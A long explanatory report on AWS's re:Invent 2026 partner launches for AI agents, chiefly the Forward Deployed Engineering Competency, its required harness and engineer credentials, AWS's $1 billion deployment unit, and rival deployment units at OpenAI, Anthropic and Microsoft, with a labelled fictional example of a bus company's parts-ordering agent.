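# AWS partner programs for agentic AI at re:Invent 2026

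## How AWS sells through partners, and what it launched at re:Invent 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out computing power, storage, databases and AI models over the internet, and customers pay mostly for what they use. AWS has its own sales force, but it also sells much of its cloud through outside firms, which it calls partners. It enrols, ranks and funds them through the AWS Partner Network. Each year AWS announces new products and new terms for partners at re:Invent, its conference in Las Vegas. The 2026 conference ran from November 30 to December 4, according to AWS's partner blog. Many of the announcements were about AI agents, software in which an AI model plans steps and uses tools to finish a task.

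### Why a cloud company pays other firms to sell for it

An insurer that hires a consultancy to build a claims-handling system, for example, pays the consultancy only for the project. But AWS bills the insurer every month for servers, storage and the AI model's output for as long as the system runs. A modest payment from AWS to the consultancy at the start can therefore bring AWS years of usage, but it brings very little if the insurer drops the system after a trial. This is why AWS cares so much whether a partner's projects reach production (daily use in the customer's business).

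AI models add to this kind of income because providers charge for them by the token, a fragment of text the model reads or writes. Morgan Stanley estimates that US companies with at least $500 million in revenue together spend $34 billion to $46 billion a year on pay-per-use AI tokens. In its base case, the bank expects that spending to rise about 30% over the next twelve months, as Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*.

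Partners have a financial incentive to take part. According to AWS's *Powering Next-Level Partner Success* (2025), a partner can bring in $7.13 of revenue for each dollar of AWS technology it sells, up from $6.40 in 2022. AWS uses this figure to recruit partners, and it is revenue before costs such as engineers' pay.

CRN's *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) calls AWS a $184 billion company. That figure is an annual run rate, calculated by multiplying third-quarter sales of $46 billion by four. In December 2025, CRN's *AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025) put the figure at $132 billion, so the business grew by about 39% in a year. The published number of partners has barely changed. Millward gives more than 140,000 worldwide, the same number that Rohan Karmarkar, who manages AWS's technical work with partners, cited at the 2025 conference in ITPro's *Partners have been ‘critical from day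 one’ at AWS*.

### Kinds of partner, and what AWS gives them

The 140,000 firms do different kinds of work. Consultancies such as Accenture and Slalom design and build systems for customers. Managed service providers (MSPs) run customers' cloud systems afterwards for a continuing fee. Resellers buy AWS services and bill the end customer for them. Software companies such as Datadog and F5 sell their own products that work with AWS, often through AWS Marketplace, an online store that adds purchases to the customer's AWS bill. One firm can do several of these jobs.

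AWS ranks its services partners overall in tiers, with Advanced and Premier at the top. It also awards badges called competencies for particular fields, after reviewing a partner's work. In its checklist for the security competency, AWS (2026) says it looks for "technical proficiency and proven customer success". A competency helps customers choose a partner and gives the partner access to funding and referrals. For example, AWS says it offered $25,000 in extra marketing money when it added three categories for agents to its AI specialization at the end of 2025.

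Few of AWS's partners hold these badges. Karmarkar told ITPro that a little over 45 had the AI Competency in late 2025. To get it, a firm had to document its customers' results, including whether their systems were in production or still in trials. Karmarkar added that customers who worked with these partners reached production about 25% faster. AWS measured this itself, and some of the difference would probably exist without the badge because AWS chooses strong firms for it. Across all fields, AWS counted 137 partners that received new or renewed competencies or MSP designations in October 2026 alone.

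AWS also co-sells with partners, which means that AWS and a partner work on the same sale and share information about it. The partner registers the deal in Partner Central, the AWS portal where it also requests funding and sees its results. Market development funds (MDF) are money that AWS gives a partner for marketing, such as an event or an advertising campaign.

Most of the agent work runs on two AWS services. One of them, Amazon Bedrock, gives customers access to AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and other developers through their AWS account. Bedrock added OpenAI's leading models and its coding tool, Codex, only in 2026 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security*).

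AgentCore is the part of Bedrock that customers use to run, connect and control agents. AWS lists memory and security features among its functions. In March, AWS released agents inside Partner Central that advise partners' sales teams, and these also run on AgentCore (AWS, 2026).

### Why AWS says it needs partners for agents

At a press conference during re:Invent, Julia White, AWS's chief marketing officer, said that over the past year customers had put agents into their existing processes and had seen some results, "but not exponential results". White advised starting from scratch and asking what one would build now, knowing what agents can do. That means changing how a business works as well as its software, and for this White saw "huge demand for our partners", as Millward (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent 2026*.

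White offered no figures. The statement that a year of agents brought modest returns still deserves some weight, because a company that sells agents has little to gain from saying so. One would expect a marketing chief to tell partners that demand is huge.

Other AWS executives have given different reasons. Ruba Borno, who heads AWS's dealings with partners, said in October that there was "more demand than supply" for people who can do this work (Haranas, 2026, *AWS’ $1B FDE Push*). Taimur Rashid, who runs AWS's own AI engineering services, said in an August interview that partners bring existing customer relationships, industry knowledge and operational reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead*). AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told partners at the conference that customers "need your help" and that trusting an agent partly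 means trusting the firm that installs it, Millward reports.

Partners are in a stronger position if AWS needs them mainly for their customer relationships than if it needs them mainly for their engineers. A shortage of engineers can end, and AWS has put $1 billion into its own deployment team. It is harder to replace a consultancy that has worked with an insurer for years and knows its claims department.

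The point about trust has some outside support from Morgan Stanley, which found that people who decide on AI spending name security and trust as the biggest limit on it, ahead of return on investment. According to AWS's partner blog, 74% of companies plan to deploy agents by 2027, and 21% have mature rules for governing them.

Some partners also see an opportunity in helping customers control costs. Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology, a large US technology services firm, compared the present with the years around 2017, when companies moved their systems to the cloud in bulk and were then shocked by the bills. His firm plans to help customers track and manage their spending on tokens, software licences and cloud services, Millward reports. This work may reduce the usage that AWS charges for, though customers with their costs under control may also be readier to start their next project.

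### What AWS launched

Mark Haranas of CRN made two lists of the week's launches. *AWS’ 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026* (2026), published on December 1, covers launches for partners. His December 4 wrap-up picks eight launches from the whole conference, including chips and AI models as well as partner programs. Both lists include Demand Center (a marketing tool) and Amplify (a service for app developers).

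The table sorts the main items from Haranas's coverage and two Marketplace changes from Millward's. Programs here have entry terms that partners must meet, and payment rules change how much AWS pays or how it calculates the amount. Most of the rest are tools and products that partners can simply use or sell.

| Launch | Kind | What it does | Connection to AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Deployed Engineering Competency | Program | Recognizes partners that put agents into production | Direct |
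| Security Health Improvement Program | Program | Free review of a customer's security, which partners can deliver | Partial: includes checks on agents |
| Revenue Measurement | Payment rule | Credits customers' AWS spending to the partner behind it | None in particular |
| Expanded MDF | Payment rule | Opens marketing money to more partners | None in particular |
| Migration Acceleration Program on AWS Transform | Software tool, tied to funding | Takes a migration from first lead to payout in one workflow | Agents do part of the work; the partner sells a migration |
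| Account Mapping and Planning | Software tool | Matches a partner's list of target customers with AWS records | None in particular |
| Demand Center | Software tool | Runs marketing campaigns and funding requests | None in particular |
| Data-as-a-Service | Marketplace feature | Lets data providers sell datasets on the AWS bill | None in particular |
| Express Checkout and agent purchasing | Marketplace features | Simplify buying, and let agents buy software | Direct for agent purchasing |
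| AWS Greenlight | Software tool | Holds agents to a customer's rules | Direct |
| Amazon Ergo | AI model | Handles long tasks and software engineering | Direct |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock | AI model | Finds and fixes security flaws | Indirect |
| Trainium3SR | Chip system | Speeds up a model's output | Indirect |
| AWS Amplify | Developer product | Hosts web and mobile apps | Coding agents can use it |

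Only two of these are strictly programs, and only the Forward Deployed Engineering Competency is primarily about agents. It recognizes partners whose engineers work inside a customer's team, and AWS expects their projects to reach production in 45 to 90 days, according to *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production* (Haranas, 2026).

The payment rules also apply to partners that don't build agents, so they may matter to more firms. Julia Chen, the AWS vice president responsible for partner programs, told Haranas that AWS plans to move its incentive programs onto Revenue Measurement one by one during 2027.

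OpenAI is offering each eligible customer in essential services $50,000 in AWS credits to encourage use of its security model GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock, Haranas reports. The credits total $25 million, enough for 500 customers to receive the full amount. They go to customers, so partners gain only indirectly, from any work those customers then hire them to do.

Among the products, Greenlight gives partners the clearest new work to sell. A customer writes rules for its agents in ordinary language, or lets Greenlight draft them from company procedures and records of the agents' past actions. Greenlight then checks the rules for gaps and conflicts using automated reasoning, a method based on mathematical proof. It can catch two permissions that are harmless separately but together would let an agent do something nobody intended. Once the customer approves the rules, Greenlight enforces them outside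 the agent, which cannot see or change them, and blocks forbidden actions before they run.

The proof covers only compliance with the rules as written. Someone still has to judge whether those rules are right for a bank or a hospital, and a partner who knows the industry can help. Millward reports that the research firm IDC expects partners to build ready-made sets of rules for regulated industries. AWS has so far released Greenlight only as a preview, but Accenture, PwC, Presidio and Caylent were among the firms already using it.

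Ergo is a model with 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It is the first model that Amazon has both developed itself and released with open weights, so companies can download it and run it on their own machines. Sharan Gurunathan of Presidio told Haranas that the release confirmed where the market is going. Ergo fits awkwardly with AWS's usual arrangement with partners, because a customer that runs the model on its own hardware pays AWS nothing for the computing.

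Amplify differs from the other launches on a list of partner announcements. It combines hosting, a database, user sign-in and an automatically generated connection to the data, and AWS says a developer can go from code to a live app in under a minute. It suits coding agents, but it produces ordinary web or mobile apps, and neither Haranas nor Millward mentions any entry terms or payments for partners. Amazon presents it as a general product in its *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026), which lists it with Ergo and Greenlight among the main stories, none of which covers a partner program.

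AWS said before the conference that it had almost three times as many partner launches as the previous year, according to ChannelBuzz.ca's *AWS rebuilds its MSP program around AI agents* (2026). AWS's *reCap Summary 2025* (2026) lists eight partner announcements for 2025, including three made before the conference opened. That would put the 2026 total at a little under 24, but AWS may well have counted differently in 2026.

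Some of the launches were not entirely new. AWS's security blog was already recommending the Security Health Improvement Program to customers in the spring of 2026. Account Mapping and Planning resembles a tool that AWS (2026) added to Partner Central in June, which let partners upload sales leads and learn how likely each customer was to buy through Marketplace and which AWS programs the account qualified for. The November version works on a whole list of target accounts in any country, including accounts for which the partner has no deal registered with AWS. Chen told Haranas that if AWS has no record of a company on the list, nobody at AWS will see that the partner entered it. That assurance may matter more than the matching to partners wary of showing AWS their prospects.

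## The Forward Deployed Engineering Competency

A forward deployed engineer (FDE) works inside a customer's team, builds a system and stays until the customer uses it in daily business. Many firms now sell this work, but they mean different things by the title. *AWS Star Caylent’s FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Val Henderson, chief executive of the consultancy Caylent, as saying that the easy course is to "slap an FDE title on this person". Julia Chen of AWS told Haranas that there was a "big question" about what an FDE is and how a firm can know that it meets AWS's standard.

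AWS designed the FDE Competency to settle that question for its own partners. Chen said that when AWS awards the badge, it vouches for the firm's individual engineers, the technology they bring, and the firm's processes and governance.

AWS had already opened this work to a narrower group in mid-2026. Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners* describes a program in which AWS helps "strategic consulting partners" build teams of credentialed engineers. The competency has fixed entry requirements, so firms outside that group can also apply.

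### Who can apply

Haranas lists the terms. An applicant must:

- be a services partner in the Advanced or Premier tier
- already hold the AWS AI Competency
- already hold the AWS Data Competency
- have a dedicated FDE practice with AWS-credentialed engineers
- show proven engagements with AWS customers
- show a delivery method that it can repeat

AWS has given no public figures for the last three, such as a minimum number of engineers or of finished projects.

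The tier rule adds little because AWS already requires services partners to reach the Advanced tier before they can get the AI Competency. Software companies can earn the AI Competency by another route, but the FDE Competency is for services partners only.

Few partners can apply. AWS wrote at the end of 2025 that the AI Competency had grown from 45 partners to 360 since March 2024. (The figure of a little over 45 that Rohan Karmarkar gave ITPro is close to the size of the founding group, which had 32 services and 15 software partners according to TechTarget's *AWS partner competency asks for GenAI tech, business skills*.) The 360 partners are about 0.25% of AWS's 140,000, and they include software companies. More firms have probably joined during 2026, but AWS will mostly choose among partners it has already reviewed at least twice.

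The Data Competency was formerly called the Data and Analytics Competency. AWS's *Partner solutions* page announces three new categories for it: databases, relational databases, and open data and interoperability. AWS presumably requires it because an agent depends on the records it can read, and a large company often keeps those in several old systems that do not match.

### What the AI Competency already tests

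At re:Invent 2025, AWS added the three agent categories and renamed the Generative AI Competency the AI Competency. Dally, Rojo and Butler describe the categories in *New Agentic AI Categories for AWS AI Competency Partners*. Agentic AI Applications is for finished software that pursues a goal with little human help. Agentic AI Tools is for the platforms and frameworks that other firms use to build agents. Agentic AI Consulting Services is for advice, building and continuing support, so it is the natural choice for a firm that wants to place engineers with customers. Sixty partners had qualified at launch, including Accenture, Anthropic and LangChain.

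A partner can also hold the AI Competency for generative AI, and Haranas's list of terms for the FDE Competency does not specify which AI Competency category is needed. So a firm without an agentic category might still be able to apply, though it would have to prove its work with agents in other ways.

For the agentic categories, AWS carries out a technical assessment and asks for successful customer projects. The detailed checklists are behind the Partner Central login, but partners have described the process. 10Pearls' *AWS AI Competency Partner* page describes how the consultancy checked itself against the list before AWS's technical review. The reviewers checked that its AI systems were in production, looked at its engineers' certifications, and asked how it chose models, handled private data and supported customers after launch. The firm must pass the review again periodically to keep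 the badge.

Randall Hunt, Caylent's chief technology officer, said the review was hard to pass and that a third party carried it out, according to CRN's *AWS Launches ‘Important’ Agentic AI Competency To Elevate Partners*. AWS's public checklist for its DevOps Competency describes a similar arrangement, which uses both AWS experts and an outside firm.

The 2024 version of the competency gives some idea of the work involved. Services partners had to meet more than 50 requirements and document four customer systems in production, TechTarget reported. One partner, Quantiphi, said each of its case studies included a diagram explaining why it had used each AWS service, and that an AWS architect checked the diagrams. The process took the consultancy Loka about two and a half months, after years of building its AI practice.

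Applications may now go faster because AWS has launched an AI agent in Partner Central that gives applicants immediate feedback. AWS (2025) says this cuts processing time by up to 70%. Chen cited the same figure to Haranas for the FDE Competency, but that competency is new and has no earlier processing time to compare with, so the figure probably comes from the AI Competency. The agent speeds up only the application, and partners still have to finish the customer projects that go into it.

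AWS says that customers do better with partners that hold the AI Competency, but its figures vary. Karmarkar said that these customers reach production 25% faster, whereas Chen told CRN that they were 25% more likely to get from trial to production. CRN also cites an AWS figure of 30 days saved on average. Caylent's *What Dr. Ruba Borno’s 2025 re:Invent Keynote Means for AWS Partners* puts the figures at 30% more likely and 25% faster. A customer could not use these figures to predict how a particular project will go.

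### The harness

The FDE Competency differs from the badges below it mainly in requiring a harness, a collection of software, tests and descriptions that a partner's engineers take from one project to the next. Chen told Haranas that AWS expects each partner-led engagement to produce a harness "that the partner can own permanently", and that AWS needs to see that it exists. Chen named five parts, and the definitions below roughly follow ordinary usage.

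A domain ontology is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in an industry and how they relate. In a factory's ontology, for example, a part belongs to an assembly and has approved suppliers. A context graph adds one customer's facts to the ontology, such as which supplier makes a certain bracket, who may approve an order for it, and what the buyers did the last time it ran out.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers connect the agent to the customer's systems. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers a system's functions, such as looking up stock or creating an order, in a format that any compatible agent can use. Engineers can therefore write one server for a warehouse system and reuse it for every agent that needs it.

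An evaluation framework is a set of test cases with a way of grading what the agent does. Engineers rerun it whenever they change the model, the instructions or the data. Once the agent is running, staff can use the operating tools to see what it did and what it cost, get an alert when something looks wrong, and stop the agent.

Chen also expects partners to build agents for their own engineers. One example was an architecture agent that proposes design decisions while the engineers work. Another was a layer for operating agents that has governance built in.

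### An invented engagement, from opportunity to production

The companies, people and numbers in this example are fictional. The task comes from an AWS guide to building a parts-inventory agent for a car factory.

A company that assembles city buses loses several days of work a year because parts run out. It already uses AWS and has decided to run an Anthropic model through Bedrock. Its AWS account manager brings in a partner that holds the competency and has built agents for two other manufacturers. The company signs a contract with the partner, and on day 1 two of the partner's engineers start working in the purchasing office.

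The engineers start with the ontology from their earlier projects, and much of it fits. But this company counts parts on trucks in the yard as available stock, and the earlier customers did not. The engineers learn this from the warehouse manager and change the definition. By day 15 they have built a context graph of 9,000 parts, with their suppliers and five years of emergency orders. They have also recorded that one maker of door seals delivers late every August, which all the buyers knew but nobody had written down.

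For the warehouse system, the partner can reuse an MCP server from an earlier customer that used the same product. The purchasing system is older and needs a new MCP server. The engineers write it in two days, then wait two weeks for permission to connect it.

Next they test the agent on 300 past shortages and have the buyers judge the orders it proposes. The buyers find 240 acceptable. In 40 of the 60 failures, the agent treated two versions of a bracket as interchangeable. The engineers correct the ontology, and in the second run the agent gets 280 right.

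On day 45 the agent goes live, but it only drafts orders, and a buyer approves each one. Two weeks later the operating tools raise an alert because the agent has drafted the same order twice. The purchasing system had been slow to confirm the first. The engineers fix the fault, and on day 85 the company lets the agent place orders under $2,000 without approval. The engineers enforce the limit with a Cedar policy, a written rule about which actions the agent may take. The example agent in AWS's guide is also secured with Cedar policies.

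Before the engineers leave, they teach two of the company's IT staff to run the tests and add new suppliers. AWS says customers should be able to run and extend these systems on their own. The partner takes the corrected ontology and the new MCP server to its next project, but leaves the context graph behind because it consists of the customer's data.

The bus company and the partner would have to agree in the contract on who keeps what. The bus company cannot safely change its agent without running the tests, so it needs a copy of the evaluation framework even if the partner owns it.

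A partner also cannot count on reusing everything. Mona Chadha, AWS's director of AI and strategic partnerships, warned partners against treating this work as "templates", because every organization is different and wants different results (Haranas and Millward, *AWS Director On How AI Prompts Are Reinventing Marketplace*, December 8, 2026). In the bus example, the partner can reuse all of the connection to a common warehouse product, part of the ontology and none of the context graph. A partner that keeps to one industry should therefore get more out of its harness than one that takes any customer.

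### The engineers' credentials

AWS introduced credentials for individual engineers in October 2026, about eight weeks before the competency. Haranas describes three pathways that prepare engineers for these credentials on Skill Builder, AWS's online training site.

| Pathway | What it covers | Example from the bus company |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Trusted company data, systems, domain ontologies and business context | Finding out what counts as available stock |
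| Orchestrate | Dependable agents, tools, workflows, identity and recovery | Stopping the agent from repeating an order when a system responds slowly |
| Prove | Evaluation, monitoring, security, policy and human control | Testing on past shortages; setting the $2,000 limit |

Each pathway has two levels, FDE Validated and FDE Advanced. Engineers must demonstrate their skills in a test environment set up by AWS, and cannot qualify through courses or multiple-choice questions alone. AWS uses a similar test for its microcredentials, a separate scheme in which candidates troubleshoot and build in a live AWS environment. Tests of this kind are harder to cram for than written exams.

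AWS says the pathways describe technical abilities, not job titles. This suggests a partner could spread the three pathways across a team, though AWS has not said publicly which level or mix of pathways the competency requires. It does say it holds partners' engineers to the same standard as its own.

Henderson told Haranas that a good FDE needs engineering excellence, fluency with AI and "a very high customer IQ". A test environment can check the first two but not the third, because it includes no customers. AWS has to rely on the record of past engagements that each applicant submits to judge skill with customers.

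Caylent welcomed the credentials. Hunt told Haranas that the pathways "give us a clear framework" for developing the skills. The firm has around 125 FDEs and plans to retrain another 200 architects and engineers. Henderson expects about a third of its staff to fit the role within a year. Caylent had already set up its own training and badges and was among the first partners in the agentic categories, so AWS is asking for things Caylent was already doing. Jay Modh, chief executive of Intuitive.AI, which already supplies engineers for joint projects with AWS, also approved, but consultancies that have not yet trained any FDEs may be less enthusiastic.

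### What the competency brings a partner

World Wide Technology (WWT), which has $20 billion in revenue, plans to apply. Joshua Bushman of WWT told Haranas that the competency "unlocks funding mechanisms" and brings in opportunities that AWS finds and shares with qualified partners. WWT already places engineers with its customers through its Forward Deployed Unit.

AWS has not published the amount of funding, what a partner may spend it on, or how many referrals a partner can expect. As a rough comparison, holders of the AI Competency receive $50,000 in market development funds, and in 2026 they could get an additional $25,000 for an agentic category, according to Dally and colleagues. An applicant for the FDE Competency may therefore have already received $75,000. But partners must spend that money on marketing, while their main costs for the FDE Competency are engineers' salaries and the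 time engineers put into the harness. Funding that covered part of a customer's project would be worth much more to them.

AWS may be considering such funding. Chen said the $1 billion for AWS's own deployment unit is also meant for projects that partners deliver, alone or with AWS, but gave no breakdown.

Referrals probably matter more than marketing money to a firm of WWT's size. AWS's salespeople can see which partners hold the AI Competency, and Chen told CRN in 2025 that they bring those partners into a sale "sometimes when they need a partner". Customers may also look for the competency themselves. Chen cited an AWS study in which 87% of customers considered competencies when choosing a partner. TechTarget had reported the same percentage in 2024 from a Canalys poll of 303 cloud customers, who put specializations among their top three criteria. The two figures may well come from the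 same survey, and both are self-reported.

The FDE Competency is about getting agents into production. AWS has a separate badge, the Business Value Realization Competency, for business results.

### Testing the 45-to-90-day target

Chen told Haranas that the 45-to-90-day target applies to AWS's own FDE engagements as well as its partners'. AWS staff gave several other figures in the second half of 2026, but these figures did not all measure the same thing.

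| When | Who | Time | What happens by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Pinapala of AWS | "days, not months" | Partners deliver production systems |
| October 6 | Ruba Borno, AWS's head of partners, to Haranas | 45 days ("Live in 45") | Customers "get value" |
| November 29 | Chen, to Haranas | 45 to 90 days | The engagement reaches production |
| December 8 | Chadha, to Haranas and Millward | "a matter of hours" | Agent projects are done; a forecast for 2027 |

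"Live in 45" is the slogan of a program for AWS employees who work with partners on these projects. A customer can get value from a system before it is fully in production, so Borno's 45 days and Chen's 90 can both be true. Pinapala's "days, not months" is hard to reconcile with a range of up to three months.

Bushman thinks 45 to 90 days is possible. He told Haranas that it "seems like a short time frame", but that the customer has already made the big decisions by the time AWS brings in an FDE. The customer knows where the system will run and which model it will use, such as one from Anthropic or OpenAI on Bedrock.

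This is a good reason to believe the target, but it also means that the 90 days start late. Before then, a large company can spend months choosing a cloud and a model, getting security approval and finding the budget. A manager who promises the board an agent within 90 days of the first meeting will probably miss the date.

The end point is just as uncertain. The bus company's agent was in daily use on day 45, when it drafted orders for buyers to approve, and it first ordered something by itself on day 85. A partner could report either date as the day the agent reached production. AWS has not publicly defined the start or the end, and it has published no results for FDE projects by partners.

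Some indirect evidence suggests that the building itself can go this fast. AWS reports that public-sector partners cut their delivery times by 50% to 80% after completing its training module on agents. A project that used to take six months would then take five to thirteen weeks, roughly the range Chen gave. But the six-month baseline is an assumption, and AWS drew the percentages from partner stories it picked to promote the module.

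Changing how people work takes longer. Henderson, like Julia White of AWS, wants customers to rethink their processes, and told Haranas that reworking a client's workflows takes time but leaving them alone takes "even longer" in the end. Caylent's showcase is its work for Smarsh, which makes compliance software for financial firms. Caylent's engineers built AI into all of Smarsh's software development, which freed as much as $10 million worth of engineering and product capacity in the first year. Henderson says Smarsh already had clear goals and a budget. A first agent in production after 45 days would be an early step in such a project.

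Chadha's forecast of hours could come true for part of the work, since coding agents may soon write something like the bus company's purchasing connection in an hour instead of two days. The two-week wait for permission would remain, as would the weeks buyers spend checking the agent's drafts and learning whether to trust it. In the same interview, Chadha said that qualifying for AWS's FDE certifications and competencies is "not easy" and advised partners to listen closely to what each customer wants. That is hard to do in an afternoon with a new customer. The forecast is more plausible for a second or third agent at the same company, where the engineers already have access to the systems and know the staff.

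## AWS's own deployment engineers and competition with partners

A partner that earns the FDE Competency may find AWS's own engineers already working for the customers it hopes to win. AWS announced its Forward Deployed Engineering unit on June 30, 2026, five months before the competency, and put $1 billion into it. Consultancies now depend on AWS for referrals and funding for work that AWS also sells.

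### How the unit works

The data analysis company Palantir developed this way of working in the early 2010s because its government customers often could not say in advance what they needed. Its engineers sat with the customer, wrote software for its real data and took what they learned back to Palantir's product teams. By 2016 Palantir employed more of these engineers than ordinary product engineers, according to Tavant's *The Forward Deployed Engineer Is Coming for the System Integrator's Business Model*.

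AWS can use its engineers in the same way because they work inside the company. The unit's head, Francessca Vasquez, told Channel Dive that it is a separate business unit within AWS, not a company of its own. It absorbed the Generative AI Innovation Center, a team that had spent three years building AI systems with customers. Amazon says many of the unit's engineers also build AWS's AI services. A problem they find at an airline can therefore lead to a change in Bedrock, whereas a consultancy can only ask AWS to make one.

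Vasquez's unit sends pods of five or six engineers to a customer, and AI agents do part of the building. AWS calls its method AI 45: 45 minutes to an idea, 45 hours to a prototype and 45 days for the whole engagement, though the time varies with the project. AWS told Reuters that the unit would have "thousands" of employees, some new hires and others from elsewhere in the company, as Bensinger (2026) reported in *Amazon’s AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers*. The unit is starting with hundreds, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026).

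AWS charges a fixed price for an outcome, whereas consultancies have traditionally billed by the hour. At the invented bus company, the engineers waited two weeks for permission to connect to the purchasing system. The customer might have paid for some of that time under hourly billing, but the provider bears the cost when the price is fixed. In ITPro's *Forward deployed engineers are big tech’s latest gambit to drive AI adoption*, Alastair Williamson-Pound, chief technology officer of the consultancy Mercator Digital, welcomed the greater certainty for customers.

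AWS has not published its prices or explained what happens to the fee if a project does not achieve its intended outcome. Vasquez told Reuters that AWS would judge the unit by how quickly customers develop a new product or learn new skills. Speed is easier to measure than a business result, but a company that launches an agent quickly may not save any money.

The engineers build in the customer's AWS account. The central component is a semantic layer, software that connects to the customer's data sources and records what the data mean. AWS uses AI to turn this into a knowledge graph that the customer's agents consult. It serves the same purpose as the ontology and context graph in a partner's harness. Amazon argues that this keeps the knowledge in the customer's code when people leave.

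Amazon also describes a gradual handover. The customer's engineers first watch, then build alongside the AWS team, and finally run the system themselves. They keep the operating instructions and documentation, and AWS trains some of the customer's staff to promote the system internally. Vasquez told CIO Dive that AI agents remain in place to help the customer continue the work.

After this, the customer may no longer need AWS's engineers, but it will find it harder to leave AWS. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* warns that the cost of moving rises as data, workflows and company knowledge build up around one supplier's platform. A bus company could move its files to Microsoft's cloud, but it would have to rebuild many of the connections and test its agents again. Constellation Research reports that AWS expects its engineers to stay in touch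 with customers and take on further projects, which is somewhat at odds with the promise of self-sufficiency.

The early customers include the Allen Institute (a research organization), Cox Automotive, the NBA, the NFL, Ricoh and Southwest Airlines. In Amazon's announcement, Gary Brantley, the NFL's chief information officer, said that AWS's engineers and the league's team got new products into production "in just weeks", including NFL Fantasy AI and NFL IQ, which let fans explore the league's data. He also said that the response from fans was measurable from the first day, but gave no measurements. Fan products are also a less demanding test than the regulated work in finance and government that AWS wants next, where a wrong answer can cost a customer money or break the law.

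### What the $1 billion covers

Constellation Research lists four uses for the money: more engineers, market development funds, cash and credits, and allocations for partners. Vasquez told Channel Dive that part of it will pay for training partners in AWS's methods, including one in which AI writes much of the software and people check it. Julia Chen told Haranas that the money also covers partner-led and joint projects, but AWS has not published how it is divided.

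AWS has also given no period for the spending, which makes the partners' share hard to estimate. If an engineer costs AWS $300,000 a year, a unit of 500 would cost $150 million a year and a unit of 2,000 $600 million, before counting the fees customers pay. At the larger size, AWS's own payroll could use up most of the $1 billion in under two years. Bensinger calls the $1 billion an "initial" commitment, so AWS may add to it.

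On the day of the launch, Vasquez told Channel Dive that pods were normally made up of AWS staff, or of AWS and partner staff together. Vasquez could "envision" customers wanting a firm other than AWS to lead, but added, "I don't think we're fully there yet."

During the summer, AWS extended the $1 billion investment to the partner-led program that Pinapala describes, in which strategic consulting partners run projects with their own teams. It introduced the engineers' credentials in October and the competency in November. Within five months, AWS had gone from doubting that partners could lead projects to setting a standard for those that do. It has not said how many projects partners have led.

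### Rival units at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

AWS was one of four technology companies that set up such units in about ten weeks. Forrester estimates that they committed roughly $9 billion between May 4 and July 15, 2026.

| Company | Unit | Money | Structure | Staff and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ode with Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Standalone company with outside investors, including Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs | Mid-sized companies |
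| OpenAI | OpenAI Deployment Company | $4 billion | Separate company that OpenAI controls, with 19 outside backers | Hundreds of engineers after two acquisitions |
| AWS | Forward Deployed Engineering | $1 billion | Business unit inside AWS | Hundreds of engineers at first, "thousands" planned |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Frontier Company | $2.5 billion | Division inside Microsoft | 6,000 people; London Stock Exchange Group, Unilever and Novo Nordisk |

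The two AI developers got much of their deployment staff by acquiring other firms. On May 11, OpenAI (2026) announced its deployment company and the purchase of Tomoro, a firm that already employed experienced FDEs. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Ode grew out of Fractional AI, an AI services firm acquired in May, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026). Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) explains that Anthropic's engineers work alongside the new firm's.

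The four sums cover different things. OpenAI's $4 billion includes other investors' capital and pays for acquisitions. AWS's $1 billion comes entirely from Amazon, and some of it goes to partners. Forrester counts Google Cloud's $750 million separately because it is a commitment to Google's partners.

Ownership may matter more to consultancies than the totals do. Ode's investors presumably want the services business itself to make money, so it cannot work below cost for long. AWS and Microsoft can accept a loss on engineers if the customer then uses more of their cloud, but they have less reason to keep the services work once the system is running.

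Some consultancies work with the AI companies they now compete with. Forrester reports that Capgemini and McKinsey are among the backers of OpenAI's venture. According to Tavant, OpenAI has certified both firms, as well as Accenture and BCG, to install its products. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's venture as a direct competitor of the world's largest consulting firms.

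A manufacturer that wants to use Anthropic's Claude could hire an AWS pod, Ode or a partner such as Caylent. If the system runs on Bedrock, AWS earns money from the usage in all three cases. An AWS spokesperson said the company still expected to work with the deployment arms of both AI developers, according to The Next Web's *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers’ offices* (2026). But Ode has no particular reason to prefer AWS's cloud to another that offers Claude. AWS therefore wants its own engineers working with customers because they will choose AWS, a motive that has little to do with its partners.

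### The objection from consultancies

Tavant, which sells software engineering services and so has an interest here, calls the new units "a direct move into the System Integrator's core business". System integrators are consultancies that make a customer's software work together. Tavant expects suppliers such as AWS to take the most prestigious projects, which have earned the large consultancies their best margins. Jennifer Hamel, an analyst at the research firm IDC who has no such stake, said in IT Brew's *Tech giants aggressively chase forward deployed engineers* that the AWS and Microsoft units seem to take away some opportunities that partners may have served in the past. Hamel added that their launch may signal that the traditional partner model is "no longer sufficient" to close the skills gap.

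AWS also has a lot of influence over who gets which project. Customers who want its engineers ask their AWS account team, which can bring in a partner instead. ChannelE2E reports that when a partner registers a deal in Partner Central, an AI agent now assesses it and either continues handling it or sends it to AWS's field staff or the partner. That system handles sales support and does not assign engineers. Still, AWS learns about promising projects early, and a partner can't know whether AWS kept a better one for itself.

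Price is the hardest part of the objection to dismiss. TBR's *Forward-deployed Engineers*, by analysts who follow the technology services market, predicts that this work will be a loss leader for technology suppliers. Those suppliers can recover the engineers' cost from cloud usage and larger renewals, but a consultancy has no cloud to sell, so it has to charge for the work.

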